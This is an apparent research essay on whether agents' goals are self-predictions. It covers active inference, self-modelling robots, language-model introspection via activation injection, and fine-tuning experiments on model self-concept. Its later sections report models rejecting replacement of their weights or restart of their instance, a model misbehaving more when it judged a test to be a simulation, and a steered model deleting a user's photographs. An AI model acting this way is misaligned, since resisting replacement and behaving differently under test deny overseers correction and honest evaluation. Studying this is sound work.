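The most developed version of this view is *active inference*, the account of action in Friston's free energy principle. An agent can reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its observations by changing the predictions or by changing the world. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) treats a goal as a fixed belief about where the agent will end up. Because observations can't change this belief, the agent has to reduce the mismatch by changing the world.

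Such an agent picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) gives the formula, here in slightly condensed notation:

$$G(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o_t \mid a)}\big[\log \tilde{P}(o_t)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o_t \mid a)}\big[D\big(Q(s_t \mid o_t, a)\,\|\,Q(s_t \mid a)\big)\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} \Big)$$

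The plan is *a*, the observation at step *t* is *o*ₜ, and the hidden state of the world is *s*ₜ. *Q* is the agent's forecasts, 𝔼 is the average over the observations the agent forecasts, and *P̃* expresses the agent's preferences as probabilities of observations. Pragmatic value is high when the plan leads to observations with high probability under *P̃*. Epistemic value is how much the agent expects to learn, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each observation would move its beliefs about the hidden state.

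Suppose the can-collecting robot has one search left and "expects" to find a can with probability 0.9. Finding one then produces 0.15 bits of surprise, and finding none produces 3.32 bits. In the old corridor, a search succeeds half the time, so the average surprise is 1.74 bits. The robot has never visited the new corridor. It thinks there is a 30% chance that every search there succeeds and a 70% chance that none does, so the average surprise is 2.37 bits. But a single search would reveal which kind of corridor it is, providing 0.88 bits of information. Subtracting this leaves 1.49 bits, which is less than 1.74, so the robot goes to the new corridor, although it is less likely to find a can there.

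This choice depends on what the robot's hidden states record. If they also record whether a can is lying in the old corridor right now, a search there yields one bit of information too. The old corridor's total then falls to 0.74, and the robot goes there instead, even though its preferences and chances of success haven't changed.

The choice also depends on the size of the reward. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (Nuijten and de Vries, 2026) builds the preferences from an ordinary reward function *r* by making *P̃*(*o*) proportional to exp(*r*(*o*)). The logarithm in the formula then turns the preferences back into rewards, plus a constant. Doubling every reward doesn't change the choices of an agent that only maximizes reward, but it gives information less relative weight in this robot's choice, so the robot returns to the old corridor.

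So the first term of the formula is expected reward in another notation. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, concludes that planning of this kind can be a notational variant of standard decision theory, as long as the theorist is free to choose probabilities that match the utilities. Gershman also notes that an agent that maximizes utility over many steps will seek information anyway, because the information helps it later. The two approaches differ on the robot's last search, when nothing it learns can help it find more cans.

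The information term can matter a lot when rewards are rare. Nuijten and de Vries tested an agent that learned its world model from scratch on four simulated control problems. By its tenth attempt, it kept a pendulum upright 75% of the time and a pole on a moving cart upright 89% of the time, more than any of the reinforcement learning methods they compared. Without the information terms, the same agent failed to reach the goal in its tenth attempt on three of the four problems, although an agent acting at random reached it. They note that expected free energy can't be written as a reward, because the value of information depends on what the agent already believes. A reward could reproduce it only if the state included the agent's beliefs.

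The preferences in this theory are less clearly predictions. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs that constrain planning. But the robot that "expects" a can with probability 0.9 also forecasts, correctly, that it will find a can in the old corridor half the time. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) observes that the literature often uses the same symbol for the preferred and forecast distributions, although they usually differ. Treating the preferences as a separate target would remove the confusion, but the paper argues that this restricts which preferences are allowed and leaves the formula without a proper justification.

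If an agent lets its preferences influence its beliefs about how the world works, it favours plans that succeed only by luck. Nuijten and de Vries prevent this by holding the agent's model of the world fixed while it plans.

### The dark room

One objection to the idea that agents try to avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. The usual reply, which Schwartenbeck and colleagues repeat, is that surprise is relative to a model. An agent whose model assigns a 1-in-1,000 probability to being in a dark room gets about ten bits of surprise there, however little happens in the room.

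Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that this gets the agent out of the room but doubt that it explains anything. If people leave because they predict that they won't stay, then by the same reasoning they dance because they predict that they won't stand still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare this kind of explanation to B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such explanations are either false or empty.

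They also ask why a thirsty agent should drink, when predicting that it will stay thirsty would remove the mismatch just as well and with less effort. People on hunger strike or observing a religious fast seem to revise the prediction "I drink when I'm thirsty", which counts against the possible reply that nothing can revise it.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that predictions differ in *precision*, roughly the confidence the agent places in them. An agent acts to fulfil an optimistic prediction if it is precise, and revises it to fit the evidence if it is not. A hunger striker, for example, temporarily gives social expectations more precision than bodily ones. A child who sees herself as a maths whiz but finds she isn't very good at maths may lower her expectation, which turns the goal back into an ordinary belief.

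Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) add in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to explore, because what it learns outside the room makes later events more predictable. This can't fully explain why people explore. Sun and Firestone (2020) point out in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* that a terminally ill patient may finally take an exciting trip despite having little time left to use what they learn.

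Pessimistic predictions are a strong counterexample to the proposal that goals are predictions about oneself. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they bring less cash and ask friends to keep an eye on them. If people acted to fulfil their predictions about themselves, this prediction should make the person drink more. A defender can reply that the prediction lacks the right kind of precision, but then precision explains what desire used to explain.

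The objection that the proposal is empty is weaker for artificial agents. Nuijten and de Vries wrote down their agent's preferences before running it, and the agent could have failed. A theorist who infers people's self-predictions from their behaviour can't test the proposal this way.

### Probable, but only if I act

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026), a post written under the mentorship of the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines goals without using a list of preferences. The post is mainly about language models, but the definition covers any agent that predicts itself and can act. It defines an *action* as a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the agent holds it. For example, if I believe that I will grab a glass of water, my arm moves and I grab it. A *goal* is an event that is probable according to the agent's model, but that depends on the agent's actions.

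The post gives three examples without numbers. With some invented ones, they look like this:

| Event | Action | Chance that I act | Chance of event if I act | Chance if I don't | Overall chance | Goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will be hydrated | Drink the water | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.87 | Yes |
| The sun will rise | Drink the water | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| I will freeze | Sleep in the snow | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.01 | No |

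The sunrise is certain, but it doesn't depend on anything I do. Freezing does depend on me, but I don't expect it to happen.

The belief "I will be hydrated" is also self-fulfilling, so the simple definition would count it as an action. The post avoids this by restricting actions to a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs that separates the agent's other beliefs from whatever moves its body, much as a Markov blanket would.

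Side effects are harder to exclude. A robot that drives around an office all day knows that it will wear down its tyres. Tyre wear is probable and happens only because the robot drives, so the definition counts it as one of the robot's goals. For the same reason, it counts drinking too much as a goal of the pessimist on a night out. A utility function avoids this problem because it can give worn tyres a low value even when the robot is sure to have them.

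The definition also excludes some things that are plainly goals. A ten-year-old who dreams of winning an Olympic medal may put the chance at one in ten thousand. This is less probable than freezing in the table above, so the definition excludes both for the same reason. The post acknowledges this problem and suggests that athletes have a "drive", a strong bias towards the belief "I will win an Olympic medal". The bias is so strong that other beliefs adjust to fit it, including beliefs about what the athlete will eat and how often they will train.

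### Pulling a belief upwards

Ngo (2026), in *agents as webs of beliefs*, describes how a drive might operate. Suppose a runner thinks she has a 36% chance of winning next month's race if she trains and a 4% chance if she doesn't, and a 25% chance of training. These beliefs imply an overall chance of winning of 0.25 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.04, or 12%.

Active inference, as Ngo understands it, would represent the goal by fixing the runner's belief in winning at a higher number, such as 28%. To keep their beliefs consistent, the runner must also raise their belief that they will train to 75%, and since that belief is self-fulfilling, they become more likely to train. But someone who simply wanted to win would train for certain. And if the belief in winning were fixed at 50%, no amount of training would make it consistent, so the runner would have to believe something false.

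An agent could instead assume that it wins and ask how likely it is to have trained. Training accounts for 9 of the 12 percentage points, so the answer is again 75%. With this method, the answer depends on the runner's habits. If the runner had started out only 10% likely to train, a win would be equally likely to have come with or without training, and the answer would be 50%. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) proves that planning by expected free energy needs a correction to turn ordinary inference into a choice of the best policy, as well as corrections for the value of information. In three simple grid worlds, agents with both kinds of correction did better than agents that lacked either.

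Ngo himself suggests leaving the belief in winning free to change and applying a steady upward force to it, which he calls a *drive*. Evidence constrains most beliefs. The runner has seen what training does, so the 36% and the 4% hardly change. But the belief about training is unconstrained, because whatever the runner believes about it comes true. The drive on "I will win" therefore raises the probability of "I will train", perhaps all the way to certainty. Ngo describes a fully rational agent as the limit in which drives become arbitrarily weak compared with evidence, so that wishes change actions without distorting beliefs.

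Drives can account for the Olympic medal, because a drive can raise a belief that starts near zero. They can also account for the pessimist, if a drive lowers the pessimist's belief that they will drink too much. But something that raises some beliefs and lowers others is much like a desire, and Ngo guesses that in people the drives correspond to desires that evolution built in. The theory then explains how desires lead to action but does not eliminate them.

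None of this is a finished formal theory. The post on self-predictors has no full mathematical model of them. Ngo calls belief webs an informal model and doesn't know whether a web could move from a poor set of self-fulfilling beliefs to a better one, or how it should handle beliefs about its own beliefs.

### Goal-models and identities

In *On Goal-Models* (2026), Ngo proposes that an agent represents how it wants the world to be in the same form as it represents how the world is. He calls the representation of what the agent wants a *goal-model* and contrasts it with a utility function. Utility functions are "global but shallow", because they give a number to every possible state of the world but usually depend on simple features, such as how much people consume. Goal-models are "local but deep". For example, an architect's idea of a great cathedral includes how its parts fit together,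 but it may not determine whether a 40% chance of one flawed cathedral is better than a 60% chance of another.

An agent with a goal-model can steer towards its goal. A rocket locked on to a target checks whether it is on course and corrects, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the left. Ngo thinks a chief executive who keeps a company growing works in a similar way. A schoolchild who wants to run a company some day is too far from the goal to steer towards it, and first has to choose between plans.

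That choice needs a standard, which seems to reintroduce the utility function. Ngo suggests that the standard comes from another kind of steering, in which people keep their identities true. Someone who thinks "I'm a good person" picks goals and plans that fit this description and avoids evidence against it. In a related theory by the economists Bénabou and Tirole, identity consists of people's beliefs about their own deep values, which they infer from their past actions.

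When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo answered that new identities fit earlier ones, and that the earliest grew out of whatever the brain's chemistry rewarded. On this account, reward shapes the self-model early on, but the self-model later resists reward, as when people endure torture without giving up who they are. Ngo presents this idea as still unformed, and he gives no rule for deciding when two cathedrals, or two identities, are close.

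### Cooperating with one's later selves

An identity might also help an agent to carry out plans that take a long time. Ainslie, in *Recursive Self-Prediction*, starts from the finding that people and animals discount delayed rewards hyperbolically:

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{value at no delay}}{\text{constant} + \text{impatience} \times \text{delay}}$$

For example, an agent might choose between a reward of 6 and a reward of 10 that arrives a day later, with the constant and the impatience both set to 1. Five days before the smaller reward is available, the two are worth 1 and 1.43, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is available immediately, they are worth 6 and 5, so the agent takes the smaller one.

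Self-prediction can prevent this reversal. Suppose the rewards and the agent's impatience are the same as before, but the agent faces the choice four days in a row and takes today's choice as a sign of what it will do on the other three. Taking the smaller reward every day is then worth 12.5 today, and waiting every day is worth 12.8, so the agent waits.

Self-prediction can also trap an agent. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria*, another post that Ngo mentored, treats an agent's successive selves as players in a game. Dean, one of its characters, thinks of himself as hard-working. He would get more done tomorrow if he went to bed early, but he stays up because he doesn't trust tomorrow's Dean to make use of the extra sleep.

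The post's formal example is an agent that keeps to a strict routine because each self expects its successors to punish any lapse for ever. For instance, suppose a robot can earn 0, 1 or 2 each day and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per day. Each day's self expects later selves to keep earning 1 if it earns 1, and to earn 0 for ever if it does anything else. Keeping to the routine is therefore worth 10, while earning 2 today is worth only 2, so every self keeps to the routine and correctly predicts that it will continue. Earning 2 every day would be worth 20, twice as much as the routine.

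For one self to break the routine, the top reward would have to rise from 2 to more than 10. If it instead believed that its successors would follow its lead, it would break the routine at once. This change in the self-model has the same effect as the large increase in reward, but it is a change in a belief about later selves and needn't alter the units.

The punishment isn't credible, because after a lapse each later self would do better earning 2 than 0. Standard game theory would therefore rule out the equilibrium. The post expresses reluctance to do so, because people sometimes carry out punishments that no longer benefit them.

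It conjectures that a shared identity could replace all this calculation. For example, a recovering alcoholic sees herself as someone who doesn't drink and expects her later selves not to drink either, so she doesn't work out how one drink would affect her predictions about next month. The unit she calls "I" has grown from today's self to the whole series of her selves over time. *Coalitional agency*, an earlier post by Ngo, gives a reason why such a commitment might last. If I break my past self's promises, I have little reason to expect my future self to keep mine. Nobody has proved this formally, and Ngo describes the idea as speculative.

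### Telling a self-predictor from a utility maximizer

Both views predict that changing an agent's self-model can change its behaviour. A utility maximizer that comes to identify itself with its weights may stop resisting deletion, so a large change in behaviour after a change in self-model doesn't show that goals are predictions. But a maximizer uses its self-model only as a source of facts, such as what it can do, what it will do later and which things its goal covers. A belief about itself that doesn't affect any of these should not change its behaviour.

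The runner example can be used to test the difference between the two views. Suppose an experimenter convinces one runner that people like them train 25% of the time and another that they train 10% of the time, while both remain sure of the 36% and 4% figures. If training is worth the effort, two utility maximizers will both train. Two agents that assume they win and infer what they did will train with probabilities of 75% and 50%, respectively. The test works less well on Ngo's fully rational agent, which would also train in both cases. According to the post on self-predictors, a self-predictor with enough computing power might also come close to maximizing utility. The two views therefore differ mainly about imperfect agents.

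Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of agent apart by how much their choices vary. An agent that tries to match a preferred distribution of 60% milk chocolate and 40% dark will buy both in about those proportions, while an agent that maximizes utility based on the same numbers will always buy milk. When choosing between two cars, the preference may be 99% to 1%, and the two agents will nearly always agree. But people may also vary their chocolate because they tire of one kind, which a utility function can represent.

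*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* draws on behaviour that Google DeepMind's researchers observed in the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often recognised that a test scenario was artificial and misbehaved anyway. It misbehaved more when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation than when it took it for a trap. The post argues that a utility maximizer would prefer the same outcomes in each setting, while a predictor produces whatever fits the story. However, a maximizer that wanted to give its testers what they were looking for would behave much the same way.

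That reply is always available, since any pattern of behaviour fits some utility function. An experimenter can limit it by first working out the utility function from the agent's choices between outcomes that don't involve the agent, such as how many cans end up in a bin. The experimenter then changes only the agent's description of itself and offers the same choices again. If the agent now ranks the outcomes differently, the self-model did more than supply facts.

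## Measurements of self-models in people, robots and neural networks

To test whether an agent's goals depend on how it describes itself, an experimenter must be able to measure and change that description. Psychologists can shift people's sense of where their bodies end using little more than two paintbrushes. Roboticists have built machines that work out their own shape, and several research groups have altered the internal activity of language models and then asked the models whether anything had changed. Most of these researchers weren't studying goals, but their experiments show what real self-models contain and how they go wrong.

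### The rubber hand

In the *rubber-hand illusion*, which Botvinick and Cohen described in 1998, a participant sits with one hand hidden and a rubber hand in view. The experimenter strokes both hands with brushes at the same time, and after a while the rubber hand starts to feel like the participant's own. The illusion changes where participants feel the boundary of their body, even though they still know the rubber hand is a dummy.

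The strokes seem to have to match in time and place, according to *Tactile information counteracts the attenuation of rubber hand illusion*. One influential explanation is that the brain estimates whether the things it sees and the things it feels have a single cause. Suppose it starts with a 20% chance that the hand it sees is the hand it feels. Suppose also that a minute of matching strokes has a probability of 0.9 if that is true and 0.1 if it isn't. Then:

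$$P(\text{one cause} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

If the strokes are out of step and the two probabilities swap, the chance of a single cause falls to about 3%. Moving the rubber hand away from the real one also makes a single cause less plausible. If distance lowers the starting probability to 5%, the same matching strokes raise it only to 32%, and the brain would need stronger evidence from touch to compensate for the distance.

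*Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference* reports that experiments confirmed several predictions of a model like this. *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership* notes that this test compared simulations with results from a group of participants, without fitting the model to any individual's responses. Another team did fit its model, but to people's errors in reaching for a target. Those errors may depend on how the brain locates an arm to move it, rather than on whether the arm feels like one's own. The evidence that the felt boundary of the body depends on matching signals is therefore stronger than the evidence for any specific model of how this works.

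Lenggenhager and colleagues extended the illusion to the whole body in 2007. Their participants wore video headsets that showed their own backs a short way in front of them, while an experimenter stroked their real backs. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, participants tended to feel that the body in front was theirs, and afterwards they judged themselves to be closer to where it had appeared than they really were. *Over my fake body* (Kilteni, Maselli and colleagues, 2015) reviews many such illusions, with both artificial limbs and entire fake bodies. In all of them the participant's self-boundary moves, while the boundary that an outside observer would draw around the participant stays where it was.

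### Metzinger and Newen on what "I" refers to

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger predicted the full-body illusion and helped to demonstrate it. He thinks such results count against the existence of selves. In his view, the self-model that the brain builds is enough to explain self-consciousness. He calls this model "transparent" because we don't notice that it is a model, just as we don't notice the glass in a clean window. We take its contents for a real self.

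Newen (2018), in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind*, accepts that the brain builds a self-model but argues that there is also a self, which is the living body that has the model. In one argument, Newen compares the self to a table. The brain also constructs our experience of a table. If that were enough to make the table fictional, there would be no tables, but Metzinger accepts that tables exist.

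This means that a constructed self need not be fictional, but Metzinger also argues that it is simpler to do without selves if brains and self-models explain everything. Newen appeals to simplicity too, but to argue that the self and the person are one thing.

Another of Newen's arguments concerns the sentence "I am hungry". If "I" referred to the self-model, the sentence would mean that a model is hungry, and models don't get hungry. This seems right, and it applies to robots too. A robot achieves the goal "I stay charged" by keeping its battery charged, not by storing a record that the battery is charged. But the argument can't establish which body "I" refers to when two bodies run the same program.

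Newen also argues from evolution that a large part of the brain constantly uses energy to produce self-representations, and it would be odd to use so much on a picture that is completely wrong. This argument is weaker, because a fiction can be useful. Metzinger could reply that an organism survives better if it mistakes its self-model for a self.

The illusions show that the self-model can be mistaken about the body. Both philosophers accept this, but they disagree about whether the word "self" was supposed to refer to the body, and the illusions don't settle that question.

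### Robots that work out their own shape

In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson described a four-legged robot that built a model of its own body. The robot started with no information about how its parts fitted together. It made a movement, recorded how its body tilted, and searched for simulated bodies that would have tilted the same way. Once it had a good simulation of itself, it used that to find a way of walking. When the experimenters shortened one of its legs, it revised the self-model and found a new gait.

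*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) describes a version of this procedure for a six-legged robot, built as a comparison for another method. A candidate self-model consists of 30 adjustable numbers, five for each leg. A computer improves a population of candidates by simulated evolution, and every 80 generations the real robot tries another action, up to a total of 25. An accelerometer at the robot's centre measures how it tilts. The computer tests every candidate against all the actions tried so far, so the search takes a lot of computation. A full run requires 80 × (1 + 2 + … + 25), or 26,000, simulations for each place in the population.

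Later robots from the same line of work learn their self-models from cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) detects damage by checking whether the self-model differs more from how the robot's body looks now than it did from the body before. If so, the robot searches its self-model for the kind of damage that would explain what the cameras see, then updates the model from a few new observations. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), the experimenters bent part of a robot arm and retrained its self-model on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new samples. The arm uses this self-model to plan its movements.

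These experiments are good evidence that a self-model can be useful, though a robot can also recover without one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) contrasts self-modelling with methods that search directly for a working policy without first identifying the damage. Those methods often rely on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the undamaged one. Self-modelling can handle much larger changes, but it needs a lot of data.

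Unlike AIXI, these robots can represent damage to themselves, but their self-models cover only the body. Such a robot can represent a bent arm but not a fault in the program that plans its movements.

### Networks that predict their own activity

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave neural networks a self-model of their own processing. When a network classifies an image, each of its artificial neurons produces a number, called an *activation*. The team trained networks to classify and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. Training reduced a combined error:

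$$\mathcal{L} = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n} \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert^2$$

Here *L*_c is the classification error, *a* is the list of *n* activations, *â* is the network's prediction of them, and the weights *w*_c and *w*_s determine how much each task matters. Training can reduce the second term by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict.

The team suspected that networks would do the latter and become simpler. They tested this on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and film reviews, training each version ten times. They measured complexity by the spread of the weights in the last layer, since a weight close to zero has little effect, and by an estimate of how many parameters the network effectively uses. Both measures fell when they added the self-prediction task, and the second usually fell further the more heavily the task counted in training. The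 exceptions were the two smallest digit networks, which failed to learn to recognise digits when the task counted most heavily.

The networks' accuracy on their main task mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, but it rose a little on the film reviews.

A network can cut its squared error just by shrinking all its activations, but this alone doesn't explain the result unless the networks also became less confident. To classify with the same confidence, a network with smaller activations would need larger weights in its last layer, and the spread of those weights went down.

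It is unclear whether the effect depended on the networks predicting *themselves*, because Premakumar and colleagues compared them only with networks that had no extra task. Predicting another network's activations might have had a similar effect, and so might an ordinary penalty on large weights. There appears to be no independent replication. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) extends the idea by training a network to predict the effects of altering part of its own structure, but it does not repeat the original experiment.

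Premakumar and colleagues also suggest that a network that can predict itself more easily should be easier for others to predict, and so a better partner. They didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which having a simple model of its own attention helped an agent a little when it worked alone and a great deal when it had to cooperate with others.

### Asking a language model about itself

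Unlike robots and image classifiers, a language model can describe itself in words, but it was trained on a lot of human self-description and can imitate it. Researchers therefore ask whether its reports about itself depend on anything that only the model has access to.

In an early test, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second on records of the first one's behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. Later tests on models without such training found less evidence of self-knowledge. Song (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 open models about grammar and word prediction, and compared their answers with the probabilities they gave to sentences. A model's answers matched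 its own probabilities no better than one would expect from another model with nearly the same knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a finding that models are also no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, which controls how random their output is, than at predicting another model's.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) introduced a more direct test. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded a model's activations when somebody asked it about a word such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. Adding the resulting pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation makes it process the conversation as though bread were relevant to it. Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

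Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective strength and place in the network. It had to report the injection before it mentioned the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreeing.

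The ability depends heavily on the model being told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed related to the injected concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the rubber-hand illusion, because in both a matching signal leads the system to count something foreign as its own. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked about it. The model usually described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended.

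*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on open models and traced how they detect an injected disturbance. Parts of the network that respond to the disturbance suppress other parts that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Models lack this mechanism before post-training. At that stage, one model reported an injection in 42.3% of trials that had none, about as often as in trials that had one. In another model, whose developers had published every training stage, the ability appeared when training began to use pairs of better and worse answers.

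Training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. Disabling one model's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026), a Qwen model almost never reported an injection, but giving it accurate information about how AI introspection might work raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9%.

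Models are much worse at naming an injected concept than at detecting that something was injected. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), one model that takes both images and text reported 61% of injected concepts and 9% of random patterns, but it named the concept in only 3.3% of trials. It named the concept 8.7% of the time when the researchers injected it without asking the model about its thoughts. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found detection rates of 30–60%, compared with at most 16% yes answers to an absurd question under the same conditions. The Qwen model in Kulveit's study did better than chance at telling nine concepts apart, but its best score was 1.05 bits of information out of a possible 3.17.

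Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that even noticing an injected thought shows that a model is detecting its own state. They added a condition that leaves the activations unchanged but uses the prompt to tell the model that it is obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still couldn't distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations, so they may detect only that something is odd.

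*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports the reply that a specific internal mechanism does the detecting. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further and counts detecting an internal anomaly as introspection, so long as the report depends on the anomaly and doesn't just translate it into words. Singh and colleagues also require the system to represent the anomaly as a state of its own. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large would detect injections reliably without doing this. Their stricter standard is better for studying self-models, because a system can detect a change in itself without having a model of itself.

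*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested eight open models with stricter controls and found no evidence that they could report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered parts of each model's computation and scored its reports by how often they would rank an altered run above an unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, and guessing scores 0.5. In the two models where Ferrara tried it, a simple classifier that read the activations detected the alteration 75% to 95.8% of the time, so the information was present but didn't reach the reports. A model trained to make such reports was almost perfect. One model gave the same answer every time, but its confidence in that answer dropped when Ferrara had altered its computation.

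These models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, which may partly explain the conflict with the positive results. In *LLM Introspection*, Derek Shiller (2026) reran the main tests on a wide range of models, called the results "fairly messy" and concluded that other explanations account for much of what looks like introspection. The most promising models belong to companies, and outsiders can't inject anything into them.

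Models also lack some basic knowledge about themselves. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026) reports that the newest models know which family they belong to but not which version they are. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 guessed that they were about equally capable, and they barely revised their estimates even when they could search the web and test themselves. Variengien suspects that their self-models come mostly from what people wrote about earlier AI systems. If so, they differ from the self-model of the robot, which learns from its own movements.

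### From having a self-model to pursuing something else

Three claims about self-models need separate evidence: that a system has one, that it improves the system's performance, and that changing it changes what the system pursues. The body illusions are strong evidence that people have self-models. For language models, the evidence is mixed even on the first claim. The damaged robots show that a self-model can improve performance, but Premakumar's classifiers mostly don't show this.

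None of these studies shows that changing a system's self-model changed its goal. The robot with the shortened leg walks differently, but its goal is still to walk, because its engineers chose that goal and its self-model has no influence on it. Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity and accuracy, and an image classifier has no goals to measure beyond the one in its training.

The rubber hand illusion comes closer to showing how a self-model affects goals. Researchers often test the illusion by threatening the rubber hand and measuring how much the participant sweats. If a participant flinches when a knife threatens the rubber hand, their goal of protecting "my hand" hasn't changed, but it now covers a new object. The change is in what the self-model includes as part of "me", and it affects behaviour. But sweating isn't a choice between options, and the participant would presumably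 not give up much to save the rubber hand.

A second study by Ferrara, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), did find large changes in what a model chose. Ferrara made Qwen2.5-32B choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. When Ferrara added an activation pattern that other researchers had linked to descriptions of pain, the model deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials, compared with 16% to 29% with a pattern for sadness. In 2,880 other trials with added patterns, the model never named the pain.

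So a model's choices can change drastically while its account of itself stays the same. But Ferrara changed something like a mood, not what the model takes itself to be. To show that a self-model affects goals, an experimenter has to change the self-model instead, for example by training a language model to identify with its weights or with a single conversation, and then offer the model the same choices as before.

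## Experiments that change what a language model means by "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, published in October 2026, Yijie Hao and Joyce Ho taught each of five publicly downloadable language models five different answers to the question of what it is.

### Five answers to "What are you?"

Each answer gives "I" a referent, then defines what else counts as the same self and what ends it:

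| Self | What "I" refers to | What else counts as the same self | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact trained numbers | Any system running those numbers | The loss of every copy of them |
| Instance | This running process and its conversation | Nothing | The end of this process, even if someone replays the conversation |
| Family | The whole series of models, including successors | Any member of the series | The loss of every member |
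| Goal | The outcome the model is working towards | Any system pursuing the same outcome | No system pursuing it any more |
| Preferences | The model's stable dispositions | Anything with the same preferences | Nothing having them any more |

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about identity, and a language model paraphrased each one 11 times, which gave 1,200 questions. Another model answered all of them under each of the five definitions. Hao and Ho then *fine-tuned* the five models (trained the finished models a little further) on these short dialogues, separately for each definition, which produced 25 versions. A "weights version", for example, is any of the five models after training on the weights definition.

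The dialogues had to be purely descriptive, so a language model checked every question and answer and filtered out any that stated or implied a preference, desire, intention or action, made a value judgement, or claimed consciousness. A weights version therefore learned that it ends when the last copy of its weights disappears, but its training examples did not include any claim that this would be bad or that it should try to prevent it.

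Hao and Ho's conclusion that any later change in behaviour "cannot originate from the training data itself" is too strong. Language models are trained on many stories in which people try not to die, so a model that learns what would end it may already associate endings with resistance. The filter removes demonstrations of resistance but not that association. People are also bad at predicting how a dataset will affect a model. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), machine-learning researchers correctly predicted a dataset's effect on behaviour 63% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%.

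### Which changes the models refused

In the main test, the model is a deployed system that checks records. Someone proposes to end one thing about it, for example by replacing its weights and deleting every copy of the old ones, restarting its process, or giving it a different goal. Both the old and new arrangements meet the team's requirements, and the operator lets the model decide.

Each version answered each question 64 times, with the order of the two options swapped half the time. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, labelled whether each answer approved or declined the proposal. Its labels matched one author's 97% of the time. The score is the share of answers that declined, leaving out those that did neither.

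Hao and Ho report that the versions became more likely to reject the change that would end their own referent. The rise was 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for the instance, 27 for the family, 8 for the goal and 24 for preferences. They describe these as changes from the untrained models, but their results for the individual models don't fit that description. Averaged over the five models, the rejection rates are:

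| What the proposal would end | Untrained models | The four versions with other selves | The version with this self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Instance | 29% | 7% | 62% |
| Family | 39% | 58% | 82% |
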